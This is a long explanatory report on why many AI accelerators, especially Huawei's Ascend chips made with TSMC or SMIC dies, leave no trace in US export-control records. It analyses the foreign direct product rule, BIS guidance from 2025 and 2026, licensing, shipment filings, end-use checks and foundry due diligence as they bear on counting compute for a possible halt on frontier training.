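# AI chips outside US export records: Huawei's Ascend, foreign-made dies and Chinese production

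## Chips, dies and the records the United States keeps

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor designed for training and running AI models. The largest seller is the American company Nvidia, whose H100 began shipping in 2022. That year the United States started requiring licences to export the most capable accelerators to China and Russia, and it has since extended the requirement to other countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces most export controls, decides on licence applications and keeps the files on them.

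Even with every one of those files, an official could not work out where all the world's AI chips are. The files cover licensed sales by Nvidia and its American rival AMD, but not the accelerators that Huawei, the Chinese electronics company, sells to customers inside China, because nobody applied to BIS for permission to sell them. The omission is large, since the research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of its Ascend accelerators in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026.

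An omission of this kind is tolerable when the records are used to police American exporters. It becomes serious if a government wants to use them to limit or halt the training of frontier models, the most capable models of their day. Such a limit restricts how much computing power anyone may put into a training run, and an inspector who does not know how many chips exist cannot tell whether any are undeclared. According to Epoch AI, training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of accelerators. Five per cent of Huawei's 2025 output would be 40,000, which is within that range.

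It is less clear that 40,000 Ascends could do the job. Epoch AI reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips, failed to complete a run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia. But Epoch AI attributes much of the difficulty of working with Ascends to Huawei's immature software, which it thinks could plausibly become competitive as Chinese laboratories use it more. It would be unwise to design a halt that assumes the software will stay poor.

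### Three kinds of record

The US government keeps three main kinds of records on exported chips. A licence file contains the exporter's application, which names the goods, the buyer and the intended use, along with the government's decision. A shipment filing is the electronic declaration an exporter submits when goods leave the United States. An end-use check record documents a visit by US officials to a foreign buyer, before or after delivery, to see whether the goods are going where the exporter said they would.

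Many American chips have no licence file either. Nvidia's *2026 Annual Report* (2026) describes the licence requirements in force in February 2026, which covered China and other listed countries, and companies with headquarters or a parent in some of them. The government had announced in May 2025 that it would rescind a rule imposing a worldwide requirement. A sale to an ordinary Japanese company therefore needed no licence, and a sale within the United States is not an export. These chips are still easier to account for than Huawei's, because Nvidia is an American company with audited accounts and US authorities can demand its sales ledgers, whereas they cannot compel Huawei to hand over its own.

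### How factories make an accelerator

The company that sells a chip usually designs it. Most chip designers own no factory and hire a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) manufactures most leading accelerators. Its main Chinese counterpart is Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC).

The foundry prints many copies of the circuit onto a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Labels such as "7 nm" or "5 nm" name generations of this printing process, and a smaller number means more transistors in the same area. Machines then cut the wafer into dies, each carrying one copy of the circuit. A logic die does the arithmetic. Its area cannot exceed roughly 850 square millimetres, so designers who want more computing power in one device have to join several dies.

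Epoch AI estimates that the logic dies in Huawei's Ascend 910C, its leading chip of 2025, have an area of about 665 square millimetres each, and those in the Ascend 950 that followed about 400. It thinks the likely reason for the smaller size is yield, the share of dies that work. If defects land at random with a density of D per square centimetre, and one defect is enough to ruin a die, then a die of area A works with probability e^(−AD). At an illustrative density of 0.2, 26 per cent of the larger dies would work, compared with 45 per cent of the smaller ones. Real factories can do better than the formula, because a designer can switch off a damaged part of a die and sell the rest.

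An accelerator also needs memory that can supply data fast enough to keep the logic die from sitting idle. This is usually high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies. SK Hynix and Samsung of South Korea and Micron of the United States make nearly all of it. The United States has restricted HBM exports to China since December 2024.

Packaging combines the logic dies and HBM stacks into a single device, called the package. In the method TSMC calls CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the dies and stacks sit side by side on an interposer, a thin piece of silicon with dense wiring that carries data between them. Packaging has its own yield, and a failure is expensive because it can waste both good logic dies and good memory. Other factories then mount the packages on boards and build the boards into servers.

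A long time can pass between these stages. Epoch AI estimates that foundries make the logic dies for the American designs it tracks roughly 16 weeks before the finished chips ship, but a company can store dies for much longer. Such a stock is called a die bank, and Huawei built a very large one. Output of finished chips in a given year is therefore a poor guide to how many dies the foundries made that year.

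People use the word "chip" for both a bare die and a finished package. An Ascend 910C package holds two logic dies, so anyone who mistakes a count of dies for a count of 910Cs will get twice the true number. From here on, "chip" means a finished package.

### The routes of a Blackwell and an Ascend

Nvidia owns none of the factories in this chain. It names TSMC and Samsung as foundries, buys memory from SK Hynix, Micron and Samsung, and pays contract manufacturers including Hon Hai (Foxconn), Wistron and Fabrinet to assemble and test its products. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* traces the most American version of Nvidia's Blackwell GPU, which starts as a wafer that TSMC prints near Phoenix, Arizona. The wafer then travels some 7,000 miles to Taiwan, because all of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity is there. TSMC cuts out the dies there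 and packages them in pairs, each pair with eight stacks of HBM from plants in South Korea, Taiwan or Japan. The finished GPU can then go into a server, perhaps at one of the plants that Foxconn and Wistron are setting up in Texas. The American plants meant to take over the packaging will not start production before 2028.

Huawei's supply chain has been just as international. In *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) call it a misconception that the Ascend 910C is made in China. Huawei designs the chip there, but TSMC fabricated most of the wafers. By their account, Huawei obtained them through another Chinese company, Sophgo, which bought about $500 million worth. Most of the memory came from Samsung. SMIC can make the same die and has made some, using equipment from the United States, the Netherlands and Japan.

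Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that the Canadian firm TechInsights took several 910C samples apart and found TSMC dies and components from Samsung and SK Hynix. A teardown is good evidence of where a particular die came from, but a few samples cannot establish how many of several hundred thousand chips had the same origin.

It is less clear which company does the packaging. One candidate is SJ Semiconductor, a company in the eastern province of Jiangsu that SMIC co-founded and that packages graphics processors and other AI chips. The Star's *Why SJ Semiconductor matters in China’s race to build home-grown AI chips* (2026) reports that demand from Chinese chip designers raised the share of its revenue from joining several dies in one package from 5.3 per cent in 2022 to more than 56 per cent by mid-2025, but the article does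 not name Huawei as a customer. Huawei's largest system of that period, the CloudMatrix 384, links 384 of the 910Cs. The chips fill twelve racks of 32 each, and four more racks hold the switches that connect them.

So a 910C could be designed in China, use dies made in Taiwan and memory made in Korea, and end up in a Chinese data centre without ever entering the United States. American law could still apply to it, because the United States claims jurisdiction over some foreign-made goods that US technology or equipment helped to produce. But US customs officers would have had no reason to record it.

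More of the chain is now moving inside China. Epoch AI expects the Ascend 950 to depend much more heavily on SMIC for its logic dies. *China's memory giants have a record year* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that Huawei was shipping its own HBM without a named source, at a time when no Chinese manufacturer yet had HBM in volume. This shift makes the chips harder to count, because when TSMC or Samsung supplies a part, an investigator can at least ask a foreign company for its invoices.

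### One unit for unlike chips

Adding up Ascend and Blackwell chips requires a common measure. The usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e), which is a chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, the low-precision calculation common in AI work, divided by that of an Nvidia H100. *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an estimate from ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, converts 650,000 Ascend 910Cs into about 499,000 H100e, or 0.77 H100e per chip.

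The Ascend 950DT, the version of the 950 with the fastest memory, is newer than the 910C but has a third less computing power, equal to about half an H100 on this scale. A count of units would not show this difference.

A well-known weakness of H100e is that it leaves out memory and software. The H20, a GPU that Nvidia designed for China to fit within US limits, scores only about 0.15, yet ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 at inference (running a finished model) because its memory is so fast. H100e probably overstates Huawei's chips, because Huawei's software gets less out of the hardware than Nvidia's does. It is still the best unit available for a count that concerns training, though it does not measure useful work.

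### The chips that are missing

The accelerators absent from US files fall into three groups, according to where a foundry made the logic die.

Dies made abroad for Chinese buyers are the best documented, because foreign companies manufactured them and some of those companies have since had to answer questions. Most of the known cases involve TSMC. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), also from SemiAnalysis, estimates that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million dies. The earlier SemiAnalysis piece calculated that about that many could make 800,000 Ascend 910Bs, an older model with one logic die, plus 1.05 million 910Cs, which have two.

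SMIC makes most of the AI chips produced in China, though Patel and colleagues believe Huawei is also building its own fabrication plants. Huawei is by far the largest Chinese designer, but ChinaTalk lists nine others with published or estimated sales, including Cambricon, Hygon and the chip units of Alibaba and Baidu. Some of these have shipped hundreds of thousands of chips, most of them much weaker than an Ascend 910C.

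Very little public information exists about accelerators that companies design and make outside both the United States and China. Nvidia warns its shareholders that US licensing may push customers towards suppliers based in China, Europe and Israel, but gives no further detail. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* presents the broadest public dataset and gives a world total of more than 15 million H100e, but it covers only Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. The total leaves out European and Israeli designers, and every Chinese designer except Huawei.

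Sorting chips by where their logic die was made keeps an estimator from counting the same chip under both TSMC's output and Huawei's. An Ascend 910C with TSMC silicon, for example, counts as a die made abroad for a Chinese buyer, even if Chinese firms packaged and sold the chip.

Smuggled Nvidia chips also reach China without permission, but they are a different problem. Nvidia made and sold them, so they appear in its revenue and in the books of a distributor or server maker, but the records end there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e to China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. ChinaTalk estimates about 452,000. Such figures depend heavily on what comes to light. ChinaTalk raised its median for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e in response to news of an alleged scheme at the American server maker Supermicro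 to sell $2.6 billion of Nvidia chips to China.

The location of smuggled chips is unknown but the number made is roughly known, whereas even the number of Ascend chips made is uncertain. A world total built from Nvidia's sales already includes every GPU that was later smuggled, so adding the smuggled ones would count them twice. It also includes the Nvidia chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad, which add to the computing power that China can use but not to the number of chips in the world.

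## Deciding whether US law reaches a foreign-made chip

BIS administers the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), and lawyers call a product the regulations cover "subject to the EAR". Goods in the United States and goods of American origin are subject to the EAR almost automatically. A chip made in Taiwan or China that has never been in the United States is subject to them mainly through the foreign direct product rule (FDPR), which covers certain goods made with US technology, software or equipment.

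Anyone trying to count chips needs to know whether the EAR apply to them. If the EAR do not cover a chip, nobody needed BIS's permission to sell it, so there is no point in searching for a licence file. If they do, the companies that made or handled the chip may have to answer to the US government, and some of them hold invoices and production data.

A chip can be subject to the EAR and still need no licence. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, an exporter first determines whether a foreign-made item is subject to the EAR, then separately whether its classification, destination, use and user require a licence. Treating these as one question gives wrong answers for a large share of the world's chips.

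### Inputs, product and destination

The FDPR is a set of rules. BIS's summary table, *Section 734.9 Foreign “Direct Product” Rules (FDPR)* (2024), lists twelve, several of which concern Russia, Iran or military goods. Each sets conditions on a product's inputs, on the product itself, and on its destination or recipient. The one BIS wrote for AI chips is the advanced computing rule, in paragraph (h) of the regulation.

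An investigator applying the rule starts with the inputs, which can meet the condition in two ways. First, the chip may be the "direct product", meaning the immediate result, of using technology or software that is subject to the EAR and listed in the rule. A chip that engineers laid out with American design software is the obvious candidate. Second, the chip may come from a plant that is itself the direct product of listed US technology or software, or that has at least one "major component" that is. BIS defines a major component as equipment essential to production, including testing equipment.

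This condition is easy to meet. One essential machine is enough, whether an American company made it or a Dutch or Japanese firm built it using the listed US technology. SMIC has equipment from the US, the Netherlands and Japan.

The advanced computing rule covers chips that fit entry 3A090 of the US control list, computers that fit entry 4A090, and products in a few related entries. BIS sorts chips by total processing performance (TPP), a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. In the October 2023 version of 3A090, the main threshold for a data-centre chip is a TPP of 4,800. The entry also covers chips with a TPP as low as 1,600 if their performance is high for their silicon area.

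An H100 has a TPP of about 15,800, so the main threshold is roughly 0.3 H100e. A Huawei Ascend 910C, at 0.77 H100e, has a TPP of around 12,000, far above the threshold.

A chip's destination used to help determine whether it was subject to the EAR. In the November 2024 text, the rule covered a foreign-made 3A090 chip if it was going to certain groups of countries, or if the buyer, wherever located, or its ultimate parent was headquartered in Macau or a "D:5" country. The D:5 countries, which include China, are those under a US arms embargo.

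In January 2025 BIS extended this scope to the whole world as part of a larger rule on AI chips. It has since repealed most of that rule, but according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Morrison Foerster, it kept the worldwide scope. A 3A090 chip made with listed US inputs is therefore subject to the EAR wherever it goes. Whether anyone needs a licence still depends on the destination and the buyer.

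Paragraph (h) also applies to chip designs. To print a die, a foundry needs files from the designer that specify the masks (the stencils for the circuit). If a company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China uses listed US software to develop such a file for a 3A090 chip, the file is subject to the EAR. This applies wherever the foundry is, so a Chinese designer may need a US licence to send its files to either TSMC in Taiwan or SMIC in Shanghai.

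### Companies on the Entity List

BIS applies broader versions of the rule to some companies on its Entity List, which names organisations to which exports need a licence. These companies' entries carry a numbered footnote, and Huawei's is footnote 1. The footnote 1 rule covers any foreign-made item, not just AI chips, if it is made using the listed inputs and there is "knowledge" of Huawei's involvement. This includes unfinished wafers. Footnote 4, which BIS has given mainly to Chinese supercomputing and AI chip companies, works almost the same way. A separate rule covers any item bound for a supercomputer in China.

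| Rule | Foreign-made products it covers | Destination, buyer or use |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced computing | 3A090 chips, 4A090 computers, related items, and designs for 3A090 chips | Any country, since January 2025 |
| Footnote 1 | Any item from the listed inputs | A footnote 1 company is a party to the transaction, or the item will go into or help to make parts or equipment that it makes or buys |
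| Footnote 4 | Any item from a slightly longer list of inputs | The same, for a footnote 4 company |
| Supercomputer | Any item from the listed inputs | A supercomputer in China or Macau, or parts for one |

In the EAR, "knowledge" has a wider meaning than in ordinary speech and includes awareness of a high probability as well as certainty (Lichtenbaum 2025, *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*). A seller with strong grounds for thinking that an order is really Huawei's therefore cannot defend itself by saying that no one confirmed it.

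Even so, the requirement makes jurisdiction depend partly on what people knew at the time. Two identical dies from one wafer could differ in legal status because one seller knew its die was going to Huawei and the other had no reason to suspect that its die was, and a laboratory examination would not reveal the difference.

The inputs are hard to observe too. A company that buys a finished chip seldom knows which machines made it or which software its designers used. BIS has published a model certificate that suppliers can use to state that an item would be subject to the EAR in certain transactions. The certificate is voluntary, and BIS does not regard it as a substitute for a company's other checks. An outside investigator usually has to infer the inputs from what is known about the factory.

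### How the rule grew from 2019 to 2024

BIS put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019. At first this did little to stop Huawei obtaining chips from Taiwan, because the listing restricted only goods subject to the EAR, and most chips that TSMC made for Huawei were not. In May 2020 BIS extended the FDPR to chips that foreign factories made from Huawei's own designs with US equipment. In August it extended the rule again, to chips that Huawei bought from other designers. This was the origin of the footnote 1 rule, which applied only to companies that BIS had named, by then Huawei and about 150 of its affiliates.

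In October 2022, the US extended its controls on foreign-made chips from companies to countries. According to BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), the agency created entries 3A090 and 4A090 on 7 October and wrote two new foreign direct product rules, one for advanced computing and one for supercomputers. It also widened the existing rule for companies on the Entity List. BIS explained that manufacturers outside the United States were using US software, technology or tools to produce many of the chips it wanted to control. A rule covering only exports from the United States would have missed those chips.

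A year later, BIS (2023) simplified how 3A090 measured chips and extended the advanced computing rule from China to three groups of countries, excluding close US partners. It also considered where a buyer's headquarters and ultimate parent were located, to cover Chinese companies that buy through subsidiaries elsewhere. Applications to send chips to China, or to companies with Chinese parents, would face a presumption of denial.

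One commenter complained that the 2022 rule was so complex that only a few specialists could understand it. BIS disagreed, but it rewrote 3A090 partly to make the calculations easier. It also added five "red flags" to help companies recognise foreign direct products and suspicious orders.

In December 2024 BIS extended the FDPR to some of the foreign-made chipmaking equipment that Chinese factories use, including equipment with essential components, such as chips, that cannot be made without US technology, software or tools. A new footnote 5 on the Entity List marked the companies subject to a version of this rule. BIS said it wanted to counter China's effort to build an "independent and controllable" semiconductor industry. The same rule also added high-bandwidth memory to 3A090.

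### What changed in 2025 and 2026

BIS made the scope worldwide with the AI Diffusion Rule, which it issued in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. Cleary Trade Watch's *BIS Further Restricts Exports of Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Chips to China* (2025) describes the rule's new worldwide licence requirement. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025, but the text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months. Morrison Foerster say that this left it unclear which parts still applied, particularly where the rule had merely restated earlier BIS guidance.

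One result was a dispute over Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. According to Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026), BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that sellers need a licence to supply advanced chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell to any company, wherever it is located, whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China. The article suggests that Chinese firms may previously have been able to buy such chips without licences, but also reports that Trump administration officials disputed whether this gap in the rules had ever existed.

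Lawyers cited in Liu (2026), *What does Washington’s latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?*, regard the guidance as more a clarification than a new restriction. This seems the better reading, since the test based on headquarters dates from 2023. But sellers who believed there was a gap in the rules would not have applied for licences, so there may be few licence records for that period.

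BIS also tried to extend the Entity List to subsidiaries. The Affiliates Rule of 30 September 2025 automatically applied Entity List restrictions to any company in which listed companies own at least 50 per cent, directly or indirectly (BIS, 2025). BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extends the suspension through 10 January 2027.

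The suspension matters less for 3A090 chips than for weaker ones, because for 3A090 chips a Huawei subsidiary already triggers the licence requirement by having a Chinese parent. For weaker chips, an unlisted company that Huawei owns does not automatically fall under the footnote 1 rule, although Huawei may itself be a party to the deal.

The latest change took effect on 19 November 2026. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repeals the worldwide licence requirement. It also adds a requirement for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, which BIS considers unusually likely to be places from which chips are diverted. Companies with US headquarters or a US ultimate parent can receive chips in those five countries without a licence if the seller meets certain reporting conditions. (The rule speaks of "SI semiconductors", because an executive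 order has replaced "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence".)

The same rule restricts the supply of chips to data centres that rent computing power to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster put the threshold at a combined TPP of 12 million, in one data centre or several linked ones, which is about 760 H100s. Frontier training requires tens of thousands of accelerators, well above that threshold. None of the four main changes the firm lists alters the performance thresholds in 3A090.

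### The guidance of May 2025 on Huawei's Ascend chips

By 2025 the EAR clearly applied to many chips that Chinese companies had designed, but nobody in China was asking BIS for permission to use them. On 13 May 2025 BIS tried to give the rules some effect by warning everyone else. Its *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) concerns a long-standing provision of the EAR that forbids people to sell, buy, finance, store, transport, use or service an item subject to the EAR while knowing that someone has violated the regulations in connection with it or is about to.

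BIS's argument starts from the inputs. A Chinese company that designs a 3A090 chip has probably used US software or technology, and the factory that makes it has probably used equipment derived from US technology. BIS concludes that all such chips are "likely" subject to the EAR, whether a factory in China or elsewhere produced them. It then identifies three points at which someone probably needed a licence:

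- when the designer sent its files to the factory, even if both were in China;
- when the factory delivered the finished chip to the designer or seller, again including deliveries within China;
- when a company with footnote 1 or footnote 4 took part in any transaction involving the chip's development or production.

In its guidance, BIS presumes that General Prohibition 10 applies to the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. If nobody obtained a licence for a chip, it is probably the product of a violation, and a person who uses it after reading the guidance can hardly claim ignorance. Users anywhere in the world risk fines, imprisonment and loss of access to US exports. BIS exempts people who obtain a chip solely for technical analysis, including destructive testing, so laboratories can still take Ascends apart to see who made the dies.

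BIS can look up whether it granted a licence for the Ascend 910C, so the word "likely" in its guidance must largely reflect uncertainty about how Huawei and its suppliers designed and made the chip. The guidance contains no evidence about the tools that produced any particular batch. The inference that US law reaches the models it names is still strong, because TSMC and SMIC both use American equipment and one essential machine is enough.

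Lichtenbaum, a lawyer at Covington & Burling who once ran export administration at the Commerce Department, compares the guidance with BIS's treatment of aircraft that flew into Russia after the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. BIS published a list of the aircraft, eventually hundreds of them, and warned that anyone who serviced them risked a violation. The list gave them the knowledge that General Prohibition 10 requires. But aircraft can be identified individually by registration number and flight history, while the chip guidance names only models, so a company with 1,000 Ascends in a private data centre does not appear on any comparable list.

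Lichtenbaum questions how broadly BIS interprets the prohibition. In meetings with industry groups, officials said that a company could violate it by exporting any component that a third party will build into a server containing a Chinese 3A090 chip. They said the same of software updates that support the chip's use. Lichtenbaum finds the legal basis for this unclear, because a company that supplies a power unit or a cable is arguably not using or servicing the chip. He suggests that BIS publish its interpretation and its reasoning.

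The central claim holds despite this objection. General Prohibition 10 explicitly covers "use", so a company that runs its models on an Ascend 910C is in a much weaker legal position than one that sold a cable for the server.

China responded by invoking its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law. Freshfields' *BIS Guidance Targets PRC Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) reports that the Chinese government warned of legal consequences for people and organisations that carry out the US measures or help others do so. BIS advises anyone who wants to use a Chinese 3A090 chip to ask the supplier to confirm that the necessary licences exist, but a supplier that cooperates could be accused in China of helping to implement the guidance. Both governments have therefore given owners and sellers of Ascends a reason to disclose less, which makes the chips harder to count.

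It is uncertain whether BIS would still act on the guidance in December 2026. The guidance has no expiry date, and the summary of the November 2026 rule does not mention withdrawing it. Withdrawal would not change the underlying law, because General Prohibition 10 and the advanced computing rule are regulations and the guidance only interprets them.

The original list does not include the Ascend 950, but BIS called the list illustrative and said it would update it. The 950DT has a TPP of nearly 8,000, about half that of an H100 and well above the October 2023 threshold, so the guidance should cover it as a Chinese 3A090 chip. A user could claim ignorance slightly more easily than with a 910C, because BIS had not named the model.

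### Five chips under the test

The first case is a logic die that TSMC makes for a Chinese company secretly buying for Huawei, as Sophgo appears to have done. TSMC's equipment satisfies the condition on inputs. If the die meets 3A090, TSMC needs a licence to deliver it to any Chinese customer, so the front company has to mislead TSMC about the chip as well as the buyer, perhaps by describing the chip as a weaker product.

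If the die really is below the thresholds, the footnote 1 rule can still apply, but only where there is knowledge that the die will go to Huawei. The regulation does not specify whose knowledge counts. The front company knows, so BIS could argue that the die was subject to the EAR from the start. A foundry that believed the front company's story would still have seen no reason to apply for a licence. BIS tried to narrow this gap in knowledge with *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), by making foundries check more.

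An Ascend 910C with dies from SMIC presents no such difficulty, because SMIC uses US equipment, the chip exceeds the thresholds, and Huawei is both Chinese and on the Entity List. On BIS's reading, Huawei needed a licence to send SMIC the design, and SMIC needed one to deliver the dies. But both were what the EAR call in-country transfers, made within China, where US officials cannot inspect them and the Chinese government threatens to punish anyone who helps to enforce the American rules. BIS can penalise foreign companies that later deal in the chip and can try to cut off SMIC's supply of machines. It cannot make Huawei or SMIC apply for a licence, so US jurisdiction over the chip does not provide a count of how many exist.

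Suppose Nvidia ships a GPU from Taiwan to an Irish company's data centre in Ireland. As written in November 2024, the advanced computing rule did not reach this chip, because Ireland was not in any listed country group and the buyer had no Chinese parent. The rule reaches it today, but the shipment still needs no licence, because BIS has repealed the worldwide requirement and Ireland is not among the countries for which it has kept or added a requirement. The gap in country scope has therefore moved from jurisdiction to the licensing rules.

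US jurisdiction over a chip matters even when a sale needs no licence. If the Irish company later sells the GPU to a buyer in China, it needs a licence from BIS, even though the chip has never been in the United States. It would also need one to sell to a Chinese company's Irish subsidiary, and in some circumstances to keep the GPU in a data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese customers. If it does none of these things, BIS may never receive an application that mentions the chip.

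A Korean company that designs an accelerator, has it made in a Korean factory and sells it to a Korean customer is in much the same position. Its factory almost certainly uses some American equipment, so the chip is subject to the EAR if it meets 3A090, but the domestic sale needs no licence. If the factory had no essential machine derived from listed US technology, and the designers had used no listed US software or technology, the advanced computing rule would not apply to the chip. The company could then sell it to anyone, including Huawei, without needing a licence under that rule.

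Korea has little reason to build such a factory, but China has a strong reason to. Success would take a long time, because replacing most of the American machines would not be enough. A single essential American tool, even a testing machine, keeps the factory's whole output within the rule. A Japanese machine may do the same if its makers relied on the listed technology. The chip designers would also have to give up listed American software. If a Chinese factory succeeded, BIS could no longer argue that the chips were products of a violation, and General Prohibition 10 would no longer deter foreign customers from buying them. Outsiders might not learn of the change for years, since they would have to identify every essential tool in the factory to confirm it.

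The remaining case is a Chinese accelerator that falls below the thresholds. If its designer is not on the Entity List, TSMC can make the chip and deliver it to China without a licence, unless TSMC knows it is meant for a listed company or a supercomputer. General Prohibition 10 does not close this gap, because the May 2025 guidance covers only 3A090 chips. Besides Huawei, ChinaTalk lists several Chinese designers that sell products much weaker than the 910C, so the gap could affect a large number of chips, though each adds little computing power.

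Designers can also keep their chips below the thresholds. Nvidia's H20 has a TPP just under 2,400, and its silicon is large enough to keep its performance per square millimetre within the limits. In 2025, BIS responded by sending Nvidia an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement on a particular company. That works well for an American firm with a known product, but BIS would have to learn of a Chinese designer's chip before it could write to the foundry about it.

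A threshold for single chips also does not depend on how many chips there are. An accelerator with a TPP of 1,500 is below even the lower limit in the 2023 version of 3A090, so 3A090 would not cover 100,000 of them, which together would amount to about 9,500 H100e. Training a large model on so many weak chips would be inefficient because they would spend much of their time exchanging data, but they would still belong in a count of the world's computing power.

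## Checking whether a foreign-made chip leaves any US record

A chip can be subject to US law for its whole life without appearing in a US record, even if every sale of it breaks that law. BIS keeps no register of the chips within its jurisdiction. It learns about a particular chip only when someone applies for a licence, declares a shipment, reports a sale or admits a violation.

An investigator who decides that the EAR cover a chip still has to work out who had a reason to tell the US government about it.

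### Licence applications

Companies apply for a licence when they plan a transaction that needs one. With a foreign-made chip, that transaction is usually a shipment from one foreign country to another or a transfer within one country. For either, Part 748 of the EAR lets a foreign company submit its own application, which must state the quantity and value of the goods.

A foreign-made chip that goes through this process leaves as complete a record as an American one. But a licence sets only the maximum its holder may ship, and the holder may ship less or nothing, so the licensed amounts add up to an upper limit on deliveries.

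Many transactions that would need a licence qualify for a licence exception, which lets companies go ahead without applying if they meet published conditions. The most relevant exception here is Advanced Compute Manufacturing (ACM). As BIS described it in January 2025, ACM covers the development, production and storage of AI chips by private companies outside the D:5 countries and Macau, provided that their ultimate parents are also outside them. For data-centre chips, the designer must also be approved by BIS or meet its criteria. Morrison Foerster reports that the exception remained in place after the rule changes of November 2026. Dies can therefore pass from a foundry to a packaging plant and on to a server factory, each in a different country, without anyone applying for a licence.

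The November rule should also produce some applications for chips that are already installed. Data centres that were supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies before the rule came out have 90 days from 19 November, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence from BIS if they want to continue. Applicants will presumably have to describe their hardware, including chips that arrived without a licence. An operator that does not want to do this can drop its Chinese customers, or keep serving them without applying and hope that BIS does not find out.

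### Shipment filings

Part 758 of the EAR and the Census Bureau's trade regulations require shipments to be declared. The requirement generally applies to goods worth more than $2,500 that leave the United States, and to anything that leaves under a licence, so it covers much trade that needs no licence.

US export records do not include a GPU that Nvidia ships straight from Taiwan to Ireland, because the GPU never enters the United States. Taiwan's customs service will have a declaration, but US officials would have to ask for it.

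Some foreign-made chips appear in US export filings. For example, a GPU packaged in Taiwan may be shipped to Texas, where a factory installs it in a server for export. The exporter declares the server, so anyone counting accelerators has to know how many that model contains. An Ascend chip would appear only if someone brought it into the United States and then exported it.

The reporting conditions in the November 2026 rule partly fill this gap. Sellers must report the chips they supply without a licence to American companies in the five countries that the rule added to the licence requirement. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies to shipments between foreign countries as well as exports from the United States. BIS should now receive a report when an American cloud company equips a Malaysian data centre with GPUs from Taiwan.

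### End-use checks

US officials can visit only some foreign buyers, and they choose which ones largely from licence files and shipment filings. They are unlikely to visit the buyer of a chip that appears in neither unless someone tips them off.

They also need the host government's consent, because they have no authority to enter a building in another country. In China, the commerce ministry arranges the visits and its officials attend. Under a policy BIS adopted in October 2022, if a government stalls a check for 60 days, BIS can put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes trade with American suppliers harder. After another 60 days, it can move the buyer to the Entity List.

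That threat gives a Chinese company that depends on American supplies a reason to press its government for a visit. It has little effect on Huawei, which is already on the Entity List.

A check can confirm that specific chips were at a specific address on the day of the visit. This is useful for testing an existing declaration, but much less useful for finding undeclared chips.

### Voluntary disclosures

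A company that thinks it may have broken the rules can report itself to BIS under section 764.5 of the EAR. BIS takes disclosure into account when it sets a penalty, and a deliberate decision not to disclose a serious violation can count against the company. A full disclosure describes the goods, the quantities and the parties, so it could document a foreign-made chip in detail. A foundry that discovered a customer had deceived it might disclose the exact number of dies.

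The same section lets people report a violation to BIS and ask for permission to deal in the goods concerned. Someone outside China who owns Ascend chips and is worried about the May 2025 guidance could use this process to put their purchase on record. But they would be asking BIS to approve chips that it presumes to be illegal, and China might punish them for cooperating.

Companies must also keep records of their transactions, normally for five years, under Part 762 of the EAR. The companies hold these records, but BIS can demand them. For a die delivered in 2023, the five years end in 2028. If an investigation starts after that, the invoices may be gone, unless BIS had already asked for them.

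### The foundry due diligence rule

Foreign factories don't ordinarily produce any of these records when they make chips. BIS tried to create such a record in January 2025 with the foundry due diligence rule, after Huawei had obtained TSMC dies through Sophgo. Foundries have had to comply since 31 January 2025.

Until then, a foundry relied heavily on what its customer said about a chip's performance. BIS told foundries to treat a chip with more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory as a "red flag". According to BIS, some chips with fewer transistors could still meet the 3A090 thresholds. A customer could also order a die that fell just under the limit and have another company package it into something more powerful. Contracts sometimes prevented the foundry from analysing the design files, and performance is difficult to judge from a design file anyway.

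BIS therefore chose the manufacturing process and the transistor count as criteria, because they are easier to verify. The foundry knows which process it used, and it can work out with the packaging company how many transistors the finished chip contains.

Under the rule, a foundry or packaging company must presume that a logic chip it wants to ship is a 3A090 data-centre chip if the chip is made on a 16/14 nm or more advanced process or has non-planar transistors. This includes processors for phones and cars as well as AI accelerators. The company must follow all the licensing rules for 3A090 chips unless it can rebut the presumption in one of three ways.

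The simplest way is to show that the designer is approved or authorised. Approved designers are companies that the US government has vetted and publicly listed. The first list included 33 companies, among them Nvidia, AMD, Google's parent Alphabet, Apple and Taiwan's MediaTek. A company with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China cannot join, because BIS thinks it could come under pressure to give foundries false information.

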